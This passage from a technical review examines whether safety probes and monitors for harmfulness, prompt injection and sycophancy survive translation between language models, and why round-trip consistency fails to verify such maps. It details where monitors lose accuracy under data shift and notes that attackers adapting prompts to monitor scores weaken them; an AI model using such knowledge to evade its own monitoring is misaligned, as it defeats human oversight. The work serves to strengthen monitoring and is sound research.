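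They found a similar split among features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation down into many features, each active on few inputs. They had another language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, and classed features active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. When they translated features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while most semantic ones transferred either well or badly. A good average over many concepts is therefore weak evidence that a particular semantic concept, such as "harmful request", transfers well.

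Chen and colleagues fitted these maps between models from the same family that share a tokenizer. The fitting data did not include chat-formatted text or unusual special tokens, both of which a chat monitor processes.

### New concepts on familiar text

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow changed the concepts instead of the inputs. For each word, they computed the direction at a chosen layer that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation between the two models on 6,000 of these directions and tested it on 300 words with different stems.

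Steering a model towards one word also changes the probabilities of thousands of others. The test compared the pattern of these changes under a translated direction with the pattern under the receiving model's own direction. Directions translated by a rotation gave a correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones, which is 92 percent of the 0.85 and 0.78 that a ridge map gave. This is good evidence that one map can serve many concepts it was not fitted on. But the prompts were ordinary text, so the test doesn't address shifted inputs.

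One of their image experiments does vary the input. They rotated word directions from language models into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, and added the difference between the directions for a new object and an old one to the picture's representation. The model then named the new object 87 percent of the time on photos of the old object, 38 percent on photos of unrelated objects and 26 percent on plain grey images. This drop is desirable for a vector meant to replace a dog with an elephant, but it also means that the size of a steering effect on one kind of input is a poor guide to its size on another.

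In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a translation between models to look up concepts. Their atlas is a set of Gemma-2-2B features that already have written descriptions, such as chess terminology. They use a rotation to find the parts of another model's representation that correspond to a chosen feature. For chess, they found neurons in three Llama models that respond to commentary on games. They fitted the maps on 500,000 text samples and tested them on another 500,000 from the same collection, so the test text was held out but not shifted. They also use the same translated vector to find a concept and to steer towards it, and Sadeghi and Becker's results are a reason not to do this.

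### Thirty pairs of models

The most thorough evidence on probes comes from Alpman and Altun. They used six chat models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo), and fitted Procrustes maps for all 30 ordered pairs on 600 SQuAD sentences. The table gives AUROCs for mean-difference probes on the first 12 pairs, and its last column gives retention for the 18 pairs they added later.

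| Task | Translated | Native | Retention | Retention, 18 later pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

None of these texts resemble the anchors, so every row tests the map off-distribution. Only XSTest also tests the probe off-distribution, because the probe's training examples came from another collection, JailbreakBench. XSTest contains safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. A classifier based on word counts scored only 0.59 on XSTest, and one built on a small text encoder scored 0.73, so the translated probes use much more than vocabulary.

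Another way to judge the transfer is to count the labelled examples needed to train an equally good probe on B. This took at most 4 examples for XSTest, about 20 for hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 for MATH-500. The high retention on XSTest therefore partly reflects how easy the concept is to learn.

A translated probe with high retention can also be very different from the native probe. On MATH-500 the cosine between them was only about 0.13, so they were nearly perpendicular. Two such probes can have the same AUROC but make different mistakes, and they may not stay equally good on new inputs.

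### Why maps with a better fit transfer worse

Alpman and Altun found that, contrary to expectation, maps that predicted held-out anchors more accurately carried probes less well. The next table compares maps fitted on 20,000 SQuAD sentences. The first column measures how closely translated vectors match real ones on other SQuAD text, and the other two give results for mean-difference probes on the four tasks above.

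| Map | Cosine on held-out anchors | Mean AUROC | Cosine with the native probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.647 | 0.891 | 0.434 |
| Ridge regression | 0.802 | 0.871 | 0.086 |
| Kernel ridge (nonlinear) | 0.805 | 0.875 | 0.141 |
| Small neural network | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.065 |

Uneven shrinkage explains this, as in the earlier two-feature ridge example. Alpman and Altun sorted the directions of the SQuAD representations by variance and divided them into quarters. The top quarter held 97.3 percent of the variance. Ridge regression kept 88 percent of the signal there and only 12 percent in the bottom quarter, which adds almost no error on SQuAD text. But the lower three quarters hold 20 percent of the native probes' squared weight on TruthfulQA and 40 percent on MATH-500.

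For example, suppose a concept shifts two coordinates by 1 each, one from the top quarter and one from the bottom, and both have independent noise of variance 1. The readout (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.84. Ridge changes it to (0.88, 0.12), which gives little weight to the second coordinate even though both are equally informative, and the AUROC falls to 0.79. If the map had instead shrunk both coordinates by half, the readout would be (0.5, 0.5), which ranks every input as before and so keeps the AUROC at 0.84.

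Some of the better fit comes from shrinkage alone. When Alpman and Altun multiplied the rotation by a single number, the variance it explained on held-out anchors rose from 23 to 41 percent, but no probe's AUROC changed. Rotating after whitening (rescaling directions to equal variance) also improved the fit on anchors but made the probes worse.

In Murphy and Brostow's test, by contrast, the ridge map beat the rotation. They fitted the map on some word directions and tested it on others, so directions in which the fitting data varied little probably mattered little in the test too. The rotation's advantage seems to depend on a mismatch between the anchors and the concept.

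The choice of probe can cause the same problem. Correcting for the spread within each class usually improves the native probe, but it puts more weight on low-variance directions, where models align worst. On TruthfulQA, a probe with an intermediate correction scored 0.929 natively and 0.739 after translation, a retention of about 56 percent. The plain mean difference scored lower natively (0.873) but higher after translation (0.824). More labelled data in A can also make the translated probe worse. With a fixed, stronger correction, increasing the training set from 30 to 300 examples raised the native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the translated one from 0.72 to 0.62.

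Sadeghi and Becker, also using TruthfulQA, translated a probe with roughly the same intermediate correction and kept at least 81 percent. They used about twenty times as many anchors (12,800), but their models, layers and type of map also differed. The number of anchors probably explains part of the gap. When Alpman and Altun increased the number of anchors from 600 to 20,000, mean AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.863 for logistic probes, which also correct for spread, but only from 0.882 to 0.891 for mean-difference probes.

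### Anchors from several domains

On the prompt-injection test described earlier, the mean-difference probe had an AUROC of 0.781 when moved with SQuAD anchors. That is 72 percent of the native probe's above-chance performance, and no better than the 0.79 of the classifier built on a small text encoder. A shift in the data did little harm on XSTest, but on this test it revealed that the map between the models was poor.

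Using more varied anchors fixed most of the problem. Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 SQuAD anchor sentences with equal parts SQuAD prose, computer code, multi-turn dialogue and text in ten non-English languages. They also tried each new domain alone.

| Anchors | Prompt injections | Four main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 600 SQuAD sentences | 0.781 | 0.878 |
| 600 code samples | 0.792 | 0.881 |
| 600 dialogues | 0.884 | 0.866 |
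| 600 texts in ten languages | 0.899 | 0.878 |
| 600 from the four-domain mix | 0.887 | 0.880 |
| 5,000 SQuAD sentences | 0.849 | 0.888 |

The mix raised the translated probe to the native probe's score of 0.889 and worked better than using eight times as many SQuAD sentences. The gain came from dialogue and other languages, while code contributed little. This fits the error formula, under which new anchors help if they vary along directions that matter in the test. A company can't always know those directions in advance, and dialogue alone lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.806 to 0.778, so a mix is the safer default.

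The size of the gain is uncertain because the test set is small and the 30 pairs are made from only six models. An interval that accounts for both limitations extends from 0.003 to 0.208. Specialised fields such as medicine and law are still untested.

Better anchors can't fix a probe that fails even in the model it was trained on. Alpman and Altun tested probes trained on short prompts on 300 documents of about 4,000 tokens, each of which might contain an injected instruction. The translated probes scored 0.72 to 0.76, but native probes trained on the same short prompts scored only 0.77, so translation accounts for little of the drop. A word-count classifier trained on long documents did better, at 0.84. It is not known why the probes failed. Attackers who adapt their prompts to a monitor's scores weaken translated probes further, which is also an unsolved problem.

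### Averaging several source models

If a company has several older models, it can translate a probe from each one into B, scale the results to unit length and average them. Suppose each translated probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the native probe and their errors are independent. The average of two then has a cosine of 0.63 with the native probe, and the average of five has 0.79, because the errors partly cancel and the component they share with the native probe does not.

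Alpman and Altun averaged probes from models outside B's own family, without using any labels from B. On XSTest, TruthfulQA and MATH-500, where there was a gap between translated and native probes, averaging closed 38 to 46 percent of it. The absolute gains were small, between 0.006 and 0.018 in AUROC, and the interval for XSTest includes zero. Adding a second family of source models helped more than adding a third family.

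Averaging can't remove an error that all the sources share. In these tests every map came from SQuAD anchors, so they were all based on little evidence about the same kinds of text. It seems wise to diversify the anchors before adding more source models.

### Changing the model and the data together

In practice, users' requests may change at the same time as the model. Bakker and Louizos tested this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They computed relative representations from all layers at once and applied a frozen probe from one model to another. When the dataset stayed the same, the probes kept 85 to 99 percent of above-chance performance on average, depending on the task. They chose the source probe by testing candidates on other models for which they had labels, and used no labels from the target model.

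In the harder test, both the anchors and the labelled examples came from the old dataset. The AUROCs below are averages over datasets and transfer directions.

| Concept | Same model, same dataset | Same model, new dataset | New model, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a trivia question | 0.937 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Unsafe reply | 0.912 | 0.779 | 0.724 |
| Correct solution to a maths problem | 0.818 | 0.753 | 0.705 |

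In every row, changing the dataset lowered performance more than then changing the model as well. The averages hide a large difference between the two directions of transfer for unsafe replies. Moving from BeaverTails, a curated collection, to real conversations in Toxic-chat gave 0.651, while the reverse gave 0.796. The Toxic-chat inputs lay farther from the nearest BeaverTails anchor, so distance to the anchors may be a warning sign that needs no labels.

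The worst failures occurred without any change of dataset. Translated probes for predicting whether a maths solution would be correct scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model scored 0.785. On TruthfulQA, translated probes performed close to chance on Llama-3.2-3B, while the model's own probe worked well. In both cases, a probe could read the information from the receiving model, but not with the decision rule learned on the original model.

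Alpman and Altun compared this method with their own and found that Procrustes maps had a median AUROC of 0.820, against 0.712 for logistic probes. However, they gave both methods anchors from SQuAD, whereas Bakker and Louizos take anchors from the task's own training data. The comparison therefore shows how the methods perform with anchors from outside the task, but not which is better when each has the anchors it was designed for.

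Probes may transfer without a map when the new model was trained from the old one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harmfulness probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction between the average safe and average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. On types of XSTest prompt left out of the training, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

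If the classes are round clouds and nothing else changes, a rotation of 30 degrees should leave cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the separation between them. The probes kept 88 to 98 percent on the distilled models, which was more than predicted from the angle in all four families, probably because some of the rotation was perpendicular to the direction the probe reads. Measuring the angle is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

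Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection that includes harmless requests written to sound harmful. Here too, changing the data affected the probes' performance more than changing the model. On the base models, the AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest but 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench. Moving the probes to a successor model then changed the OR-Bench AUROC by only −0.015 to +0.053. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.640, almost as high as the weakest base-model probe.

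The studies differ in what their test inputs were new to:

| Test | Outside the map's anchor data? | Outside the concept's own examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker, truthfulness and sentiment | Yes | No |
| Alpman and Altun, hh-rlhf, TruthfulQA, MATH-500 | Yes | No |
| Alpman and Altun, XSTest and prompt injections | Yes | Yes |
| Bakker and Louizos, same dataset | No | No |
| Bakker and Louizos, new dataset | Yes | Yes |
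| Tsatsos, OR-Bench | No map | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, language of the reply | Yes | Yes |
| Puri and colleagues, atlas lookup | No | No |
| Murphy and Brostow, language models | New words, ordinary text | New words, ordinary text |

### Thresholds need fresh data

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks inputs, but a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging them. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold flags 5 percent of them. If all scores are 1.15 higher in a new domain, the ranking stays the same but the false-alarm rate rises to 31 percent.

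Alpman and Altun also measured this rate on XSTest, using a threshold set to give 5 percent false alarms on harmless prompts from the prompt-injection training collection. The translated probes flagged 31 percent of the safe requests and native probes flagged 27 percent, so most of the increase in false alarms came from the change of data.

The remedy is to set the threshold using scores from harmless requests in the new domain, which requires no harmful examples. With 125 safe XSTest prompts, the typical false-alarm rate on the remaining safe prompts was 5 percent, although it exceeded 10 percent in the worst twentieth of cases. Any score would meet the false-alarm target on average with this method, so probes should be compared by how many unsafe requests they still catch. Translated mean-difference probes caught 81 percent and native ones 86 percent, but translated logistic probes caught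 51 percent.

Changing the model can also shift a probe's scores while preserving how it ranks prompts. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming requests in the base models, and 38 to 68 percent in the distilled ones. Choosing the threshold on XSTest caused the opposite error. A threshold that caught 90 percent of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

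### A lost direction or different behaviour

Recalibration can't help if the two models behave differently on the same request. In the sycophancy test described earlier, Alpman and Altun separated this problem from translation error by using three scores: (a) the source probe's outputs in A against A's labels, (b) the same outputs against B's labels, and (c) the translated probe's outputs in B against B's labels. The drop from (a) to (b) comes from the models' different behaviour, because nothing has been translated yet, and the drop from (b) to (c) comes from the direction being lost in translation.

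| Prompts and probe | a | b | c | Loss from behaviour | Loss from direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the models' own answers, mean difference | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.113 | 0.002 |
| Against the models' own answers, logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 0.193 | 0.188 |
| All 300, mean difference | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| All 300, logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 0.126 | 0.071 |

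The first row repeats the earlier result, which showed almost no loss from translation. But a logistic probe on the same prompts lost as much from translation as from the difference in behaviour. On the full set of prompts, the mean difference also lost more from translation, although the intervals are wide and the test covers only 32 claims. The difference in sycophantic behaviour between the models therefore explains a particular probe's failure on particular prompts, and the comparison has to be repeated when the probe or the prompts change.

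Transfer can also work between models that behave differently. Sadeghi and Becker tested the concept "unknown", which covers questions a model fails to answer correctly in any of six attempts. Their three models agreed only moderately on which questions were unknown, yet translated probes kept 89 to 96 percent of the native probes' above-chance performance. Translated steering vectors did much worse, producing 30 to 79 percent of the native vectors' effect on how often B declined to answer questions it was unsure about.

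For concepts like these, the company can simply train a new probe instead. It can run B on a set of prompts, record whether B gives in to the user or fails to answer correctly, and train the probe on the results. Labelling sycophancy takes no human judgement, and labelling "unknown" takes only an answer key. Translation is more useful for concepts such as harmfulness, where someone has to judge every example.

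## What does a round trip between two networks prove?

If labels for a concept are expensive, testing its translation is expensive too. A round trip seems to avoid this problem because it needs no concept labels. One map takes a representation from network A to network B, another takes the result back to A, and the test measures how far the returned representation is from the original. A company could run this test on every request it receives.

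### The cycle loss

Let T be the map from A to B and T′ the map from B back to A. The pair is cycle-consistent if both kinds of trip end where they began:

forward: T′(T(h_A(x))) ≈ h_A(x)

backward: T(T′(h_B(x))) ≈ h_B(x)

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, used this property to train image translators. Their system, CycleGAN, can turn horses into zebras without any matched pairs of photographs. Networks called discriminators learn to tell translated images from real ones, and the translators learn to fool them. But a translator could assign horses to zebras in any random order and still produce a realistic set of zebras. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle loss, written here for representations:

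L_cyc = E‖T′(T(h_A(x))) − h_A(x)‖₁ + E‖T(T′(h_B(x))) − h_B(x)‖₁

The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute errors in all coordinates. They gave this loss ten times the weight of the discriminators' losses, and found that a cycle in only one direction did not constrain training enough.

Between two networks, the forward trip only requires running A on the new input, and the backward trip only requires running B, so a company that has retired A can still use the backward trip. But because the forward trip doesn't run B, its error contains no information about what B computes for that input. If both networks still run, comparing T(h_A(x)) with h_B(x) tests the translation directly, and it needs no concept labels either.

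### A reversed concept

Suppose A and B have identical representations with two coordinates, one for topic and one for harmfulness, so the correct map is the identity. Let T and T′ both reverse the sign of the second coordinate. A harmful request at (0.5, 2) goes to (0.5, −2) in B and returns to (0.5, 2). The round-trip error is zero for every input, in both directions. But T has mapped a harmful request to the representation of a harmless one. The steering vector (0, 1), which pushes towards harmfulness, becomes (0, −1). A monitor translated through T′ ranks all requests in reverse, so an AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.05.

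The same construction works with any invertible matrix Q on B's space. If T′T is the identity, then so is (T′Q⁻¹)(QT). A perfect round trip therefore can't distinguish the right translation from the others. This also matters for proposals to translate an agent's goals with two maps that nearly undo each other.

A discriminator rules out some of the wrong maps. Suppose 5 percent of requests have a harmfulness score near 2 and the rest score near 0. Reversing the sign would put the harmful ones near −2, where B has no real representations, and a discriminator could learn to detect this. But if the scores are spread symmetrically around zero, the reversed scores have the same distribution as the real ones.

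Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, proved this in general. Call an invertible map φ from A's space to itself a symmetry if it leaves the distribution of A's representations unchanged. For example, every rotation about the centre is a symmetry of a round normal distribution. If T and T′ reach zero on both the discriminator and cycle losses, then so do Tφ and φ⁻¹T′. The proof is short:

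1. φ doesn't change the distribution of the vectors that T receives, so it doesn't change the distribution of T's outputs. The same argument covers φ⁻¹ and the outputs of T′.
2. The new round trip is φ⁻¹T′Tφ = φ⁻¹φ, which is the identity. The backward trip, Tφφ⁻¹T′ = TT′, is also the identity.

They also proved the converse. If T₂ belongs to another perfect solution, then φ = T′T₂ is a symmetry and Tφ = T₂. So there are exactly as many perfect solutions as the data have symmetries, and the loss does not distinguish the correct one from the others.

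To see whether networks learn such wrong solutions in practice, Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate a set of handwritten digits into itself. The system learned to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, although the natural solution is to leave every image unchanged. If all ten digits are equally common and writing style is independent of the digit, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to permute them without changing the distribution.

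A common remedy is an identity loss, which penalises a translator for changing images that already belong to the target domain. This requires both domains to share a coordinate system, which separately trained networks generally don't. On brain scans, giving the identity loss more weight reduced the symmetry but did not always make the translations more accurate.

A few matched pairs can do more than a round trip. In *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) trained a single autoencoder on several formats of the same recordings of human movement. An autoencoder compresses its input into a representation and reconstructs the input from it. Each format had its own input and output layers around a shared core. Without any signal linking the formats, two sets of input layers produced different representations even when they received identical recordings. For a vector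 from one set, the nearest vector from the other set belonged to the same recording only 6 to 18 percent of the time.

Training with a cycle loss let a fitted linear map predict the representations from one another almost perfectly, but their direct agreement stayed near zero. When Brito and colleagues instead supplied 64 matched clips, the nearest vector was the right one 88 to 90 percent of the time, and matching vectors had an average cosine of about 0.82. Their explanation for the near-zero agreement resembles the sign flip. Reordering a format's coordinates and reversing some of their signs leaves the reconstruction just as good if its decoder is adjusted to compensate.

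Maps fitted on anchors are therefore less prone to this problem than maps trained only on cycles, because matched anchors determine the sign of any direction along which they clearly vary. Along directions where the anchors hardly vary, a Procrustes map can still have the wrong sign, and a round trip won't reveal it.

### A signal hidden in the translation

A round trip can also succeed by carrying information in a form that means nothing in the receiving domain. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this using about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. Their CycleGAN turned a photograph into a map and then back into a photograph nearly identical to the original. It restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey in the map.

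The map did contain the dots' positions, in a signal too faint to see. Chu and colleagues showed this by adding noise to the maps before the return trip. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 of the 256 brightness levels changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied slowly across the image, had little effect, so the return network relied mostly on fine detail rather than the visible streets and buildings.

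The training objective rewards this behaviour. Many photographs fit the same map, because roofs can differ in colour and trees in position. A faithful map leaves these details out, so no return network could restore them from it. To lower the cycle loss, the two networks have to hide the details in the map, and the discriminators don't penalise this as long as the map still looks real.

Chu and colleagues connected this to adversarial attacks. They started with an arbitrary map and adjusted its pixels until the return network produced a photograph of their choice. For virtually any starting map, a change too small to see was enough. The necessary change shrank as training continued, so the return network was becoming more sensitive. Training was in effect teaching the forward network to produce adversarial inputs and the return network to respond to them.

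The same thing can happen with representations. Suppose A has coordinates for topic and drug dose, while B has no feature for dose but has an idle coordinate that stays near zero. T could write a thousandth of the dose into the idle coordinate, and T′ could multiply it by 1,000. The input (1, 2) would go to (1, 0.002) and return to (1, 2) with no error, even though B doesn't distinguish safe doses from dangerous ones. A disturbance of 0.002 in the idle coordinate would change the returned dose by 2.

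This suggests adding a little noise to the translated vector before sending it back, as an extra check. If the returned vector changes by much more than the size of the noise, the round trip depends on a signal too small to stand out from B's ordinary variation. A linear T′ can amplify the noise by at most its largest singular value, which is 1,000 in this example and 1 for a rotation. Ridge regression discourages such large values, so hidden signals are mainly a risk for maps trained on the cycle loss.

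A lower cycle error can also come with a worse translation. *World Translation* (2026) trains translators between simulated and real-world dynamics, using discriminator, cycle and identity losses. Removing the identity loss reduced the cycle error from 0.034 to 0.026 but raised the prediction error from 0.401 to 0.483. Removing the cycle loss gave an even higher prediction error of 0.681. The cycle loss was therefore useful for training, but choosing the version with the lowest cycle error would have meant choosing one with a higher prediction error.

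### What the error measures for maps fitted on anchors

For maps fitted on anchors, the meaning of the round-trip error depends on the fitting method. If R is a full orthogonal map between spaces of equal size and the return map is its transpose, the error is always zero, because RᵀR is the identity. For example, a quarter turn sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and its transpose sends that back to (3, 4). The error would be zero even if the correct map were a reflection or the input were random noise, so it gives no evidence that R translates concepts correctly.

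Fitting the return map separately on the same pairs still gives the transpose of the forward map, so the round trip returns every vector unchanged. Swapping the two networks turns the matrix USVᵀ in the Procrustes solution into VSUᵀ, so the solution changes from R = UVᵀ to VUᵀ, which is Rᵀ. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) includes round trips among its tests of orthogonal maps between models trained to match images with text. If the forward and reverse maps were fitted on the same pairs, those round trips could not have failed.

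When the spaces differ in size, the result depends on where the trip starts. Suppose A has 4,096 coordinates and B has 2,560, with enough anchors to determine the largest possible map that preserves lengths within its range. A trip from B through A and back always returns every vector unchanged, because A can hold all of B's dimensions. A trip from A through B and back loses at least 1,536 dimensions, including any that A doesn't use.

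With few anchors, the map covers only their span, at most 599 dimensions in Alpman and Altun's tests. Applying the map and then its transpose projects the input onto the span of A's anchors. Suppose the anchors span the first two of three dimensions and the input, after subtracting the anchors' mean, is (3, 4, 12). The round trip returns (3, 4, 0), whatever rotation the map applies. The error is 12, so 144/169, or 85 percent, of the input's squared length lies outside the span. An input at (3, 4, 0) returns with no error, even if the map sends it to the opposite concept in B.

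So in this case the error measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how well the map translates it. The company can compute it from A's anchors without fitting a map. For a monitor on B, the backward trip gives the corresponding measure using B's anchors. The error could help flag text unlike the anchors, but it will also rise for harmless novelty, such as an unusual format that doesn't affect the probe.

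Alpman and Altun found some evidence against relying on the span alone. The share of a probe's weight in the leading directions of the anchors had a correlation of only 0.01 with retention across their four main tasks, although they had predicted that probes with a larger share would transfer better. Projecting the probes onto the anchors' subspace before translation raised the AUROC by 0.066 on TruthfulQA, but lowered it by 0.091 on XSTest and 0.121 on MATH-500. They tested probes rather than inputs, but their results show that the share of a vector inside the span can be a poor guide to how well a concept transfers.

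### Finding directions that get lost

Round trips are more informative when T and T′ come from two separate regressions. Suppose one feature in each network has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two features have correlation ρ. The best linear prediction of either feature from the other then has slope ρ, so the round trip multiplies the original feature by ρ². This returns 81 percent of the feature's value when the correlation is 0.9 and 9 percent when it is 0.3.

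Suppose A encodes topic and dose, while B encodes topic exactly and its other coordinate is unrelated noise. With many anchors, both regressions learn a slope of 1 for topic and 0 for everything else. The input (1, 2) becomes (1, 0) in B and returns as (1, 0), an error of 2, all of it in the dose. Unlike the projection, this result depends on how the two networks are related.

With many coordinates, the same calculation works for directions. If both regressions use ordinary least squares, the eigenvalues of T′T are the squared canonical correlations between the networks. The round trip returns a direction almost unchanged if its eigenvalue is near 1 and shrinks it almost to nothing if its eigenvalue is near 0. The company could also compare T′Tv with v for a steering vector v, to check whether the round trip preserves that concept. This still requires no labels beyond those used to produce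 v.

This works without a penalty only if the anchors outnumber the coordinates. With only 600 anchors for 4,096 coordinates, the smallest matrices that fit will generally match every anchor exactly in both directions. The round trip then returns every anchor perfectly, even if the networks' representations are unrelated, and is again a projection onto the anchors' span.

A ridge penalty avoids the exact fit but can make B look worse than it is. In the earlier example of two identical networks, with ridge slopes of 0.96 and 0.20, a round trip returns 92 percent of the common feature but only 4 percent of the rare one. The input (−1, 2) comes back as about (−0.92, 0.08). The round trip thus reveals a flaw in a map that explained 99.2 percent of the variance on its anchors. The loss comes from the map and not from B, which encodes the rare feature perfectly.

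A direction can therefore disappear because B doesn't encode it, the anchors hardly vary along it, or the relation isn't linear. Refitting on anchors that vary more along the lost direction helps distinguish these causes. In the ridge example, raising the rare feature's variance to 1 would increase the share of it that returns from 4 to 92 percent. If refitting changes nothing, B probably doesn't encode the feature in a form that a linear map can use.

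### How vec2vec combines its losses

Vec2vec has no paired anchors to fit a regression on, so it needs several losses to replace them. Each model has its own input and output layers, connected through a common space. Jha and colleagues trained these parts with four kinds of loss:

- Discriminators compare translated vectors with real ones, and also compare the two models' vectors in the common space.
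- A reconstruction loss requires a vector to survive a trip into the common space and back to its own model.
- The cycle loss requires it to survive a trip through the other model's space.
- A fourth loss requires the dot product between any two texts' vectors to stay the same after translation.

The fourth loss rules out most of the wrong maps that cycles allow. A map that preserves all dot products can only rotate or reflect the vectors. Since the discriminators also require the right distribution, the remaining wrong solutions are rotations and reflections that map the cloud of vectors onto itself. Real text embeddings are apparently irregular enough to have few of these.

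Jha and colleagues removed each loss in turn for one pair of models, gte and gtr, to see whether it was necessary. Random guessing among 8,192 candidates would again give a mean rank of about 4,096.

| Training | Mean cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| Without the cycle loss | 0.50 | 0% | 3,941 |
| Without the dot-product loss | 0.58 | 0% | 4,197 |
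| Without discriminators in the common space | 0.49 | 0% | 3,897 |
| Without the cycle and dot-product losses | 0.47 | 0% | 3,365 |

The translator in the third row still trained on the cycle loss and the discriminators' losses, yet it was no better than chance at identifying texts. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment can't show how much of the failure was due to symmetries. Training was unstable, and the full system also dropped to 0 percent without tuned settings, so some of the reduced versions may have failed because the settings no longer suited them.

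The common space also allows a finer comparison. One proposal is to send A's vector on two round trips, one through the common space only and the other through B. The first trip loses whatever the common space can't hold, and the second also loses whatever B's space can't hold. If A's vector is (1, 2, 3) and the trips return (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0), the difference between the two results, (0, 2, 0), would be something that A represents and B doesn't.

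The difference between A's original vector and its round-trip version could help find concepts that a successor model has lost, but vec2vec's cycle loss trains the translator to make this difference small. The translator might do so by encoding A's information in faint variations of B's vectors, as CycleGAN did with the roofs. Before trusting a small difference, one should add noise to the vector in B's space and then translate it back. It would be even better to translate back B's own vector for the same text, since that vector can't contain a detail that B never computed.

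### Three networks and two hops

With a third network, one can translate from A to C both directly and through B, and compare the results. Unlike a round trip between two rotations, this comparison can fail. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) points out that separately fitted maps often disagree in this way, even when each works well for its own pair. By contrast, *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* found that the composed map almost matched the direct one for every set of three models it tested.

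Comparing the direct route from A to C with the route through B can still miss a consistent error. Suppose the maps from A to B and from A to C both reverse harmfulness, while the map from B to C is correct. Both routes then reverse the concept once, so they agree even though both are wrong. In general, a mistake about how to read A's coordinates affects every route out of A equally.

Achara and colleagues make the routes agree by construction. They fit one rotation from each model into a shared space, and translate from A to B by applying A's rotation and then the transpose of B's. To find the rotations, they repeatedly average all the models' rotated vectors and refit each rotation to match the average. Every loop through these maps closes exactly, so loop closure can't serve as a test. The method can still improve the translation. Two image models trained on different views of the data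 had a poor direct map, and stitching accuracy between them rose steadily as Achara and colleagues added more models.

Labels show more clearly what a chain loses. Alpman and Altun moved probes from A to B and then to C, using a separate set of 600 SQuAD sentences for each step. Their four original models give 24 chains. The table shows how much of the above-chance performance of a probe translated directly from A to C each chain kept.

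| Task | Median chain | Worst chain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Database queries against ordinary questions | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 97.2% | 47.1% |
| True statements (TruthfulQA) | 95.7% | 63.2% |
| Hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 95.7% | 47.8% |

The medians are surprisingly good. The first map's outputs always lie in the span of its own anchors in B, and the second map uses only the part of them that lies in the span of different anchors. If the two spans were unrelated, the second would capture on average only 15 to 23 percent of the squared length of a vector in the first, depending on B's size. The two sets of sentences must therefore cover many of the same useful directions, as expected given that they come from the same source. Anchors from two different domains would be a harder test.

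The worst chains matter more for safety. If a direct probe for harmful requests has an AUROC of 0.95, keeping 47.1 percent of its above-chance performance lowers that to 0.71. A company that translates its monitor from each model to the next could have such a chain after only two upgrades. Errors can also grow along a chain, as they do in embedding translation, so translating from the original model each time is safer if that model still runs.

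### Does round-trip error work as an alarm?

The round-trip error might be higher on inputs where the translation fails, which would make it useful even if it doesn't prove that a translation is right. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this from 2025 or 2026 for maps between networks' representations. The closest evidence comes from physics simulations and text translation.

In *Round-Trip Consistency*, Scheinker (2026) trained one model to simulate a magnetised fluid both forwards and backwards in time. Running it forwards and then backwards for the same number of steps should restore the starting state. For a fixed number of steps, ranking simulations by round-trip error closely matched ranking them by true error, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98. The correlation within a single simulation was weaker, at 0.69. Round-trip error also identified a type of flow outside the training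 distribution with an AUROC of 0.98, whereas methods based on the spread of repeated samples tended to rank that flow as less unusual than the training flows.

These results are encouraging, but a simulation has a definite earlier state to return to, and physics links the forward and backward directions. Two maps between networks can both be wrong in ways that cancel. For example, a rotation followed by its transpose always returns the original vector, even if the rotation is the wrong translation.

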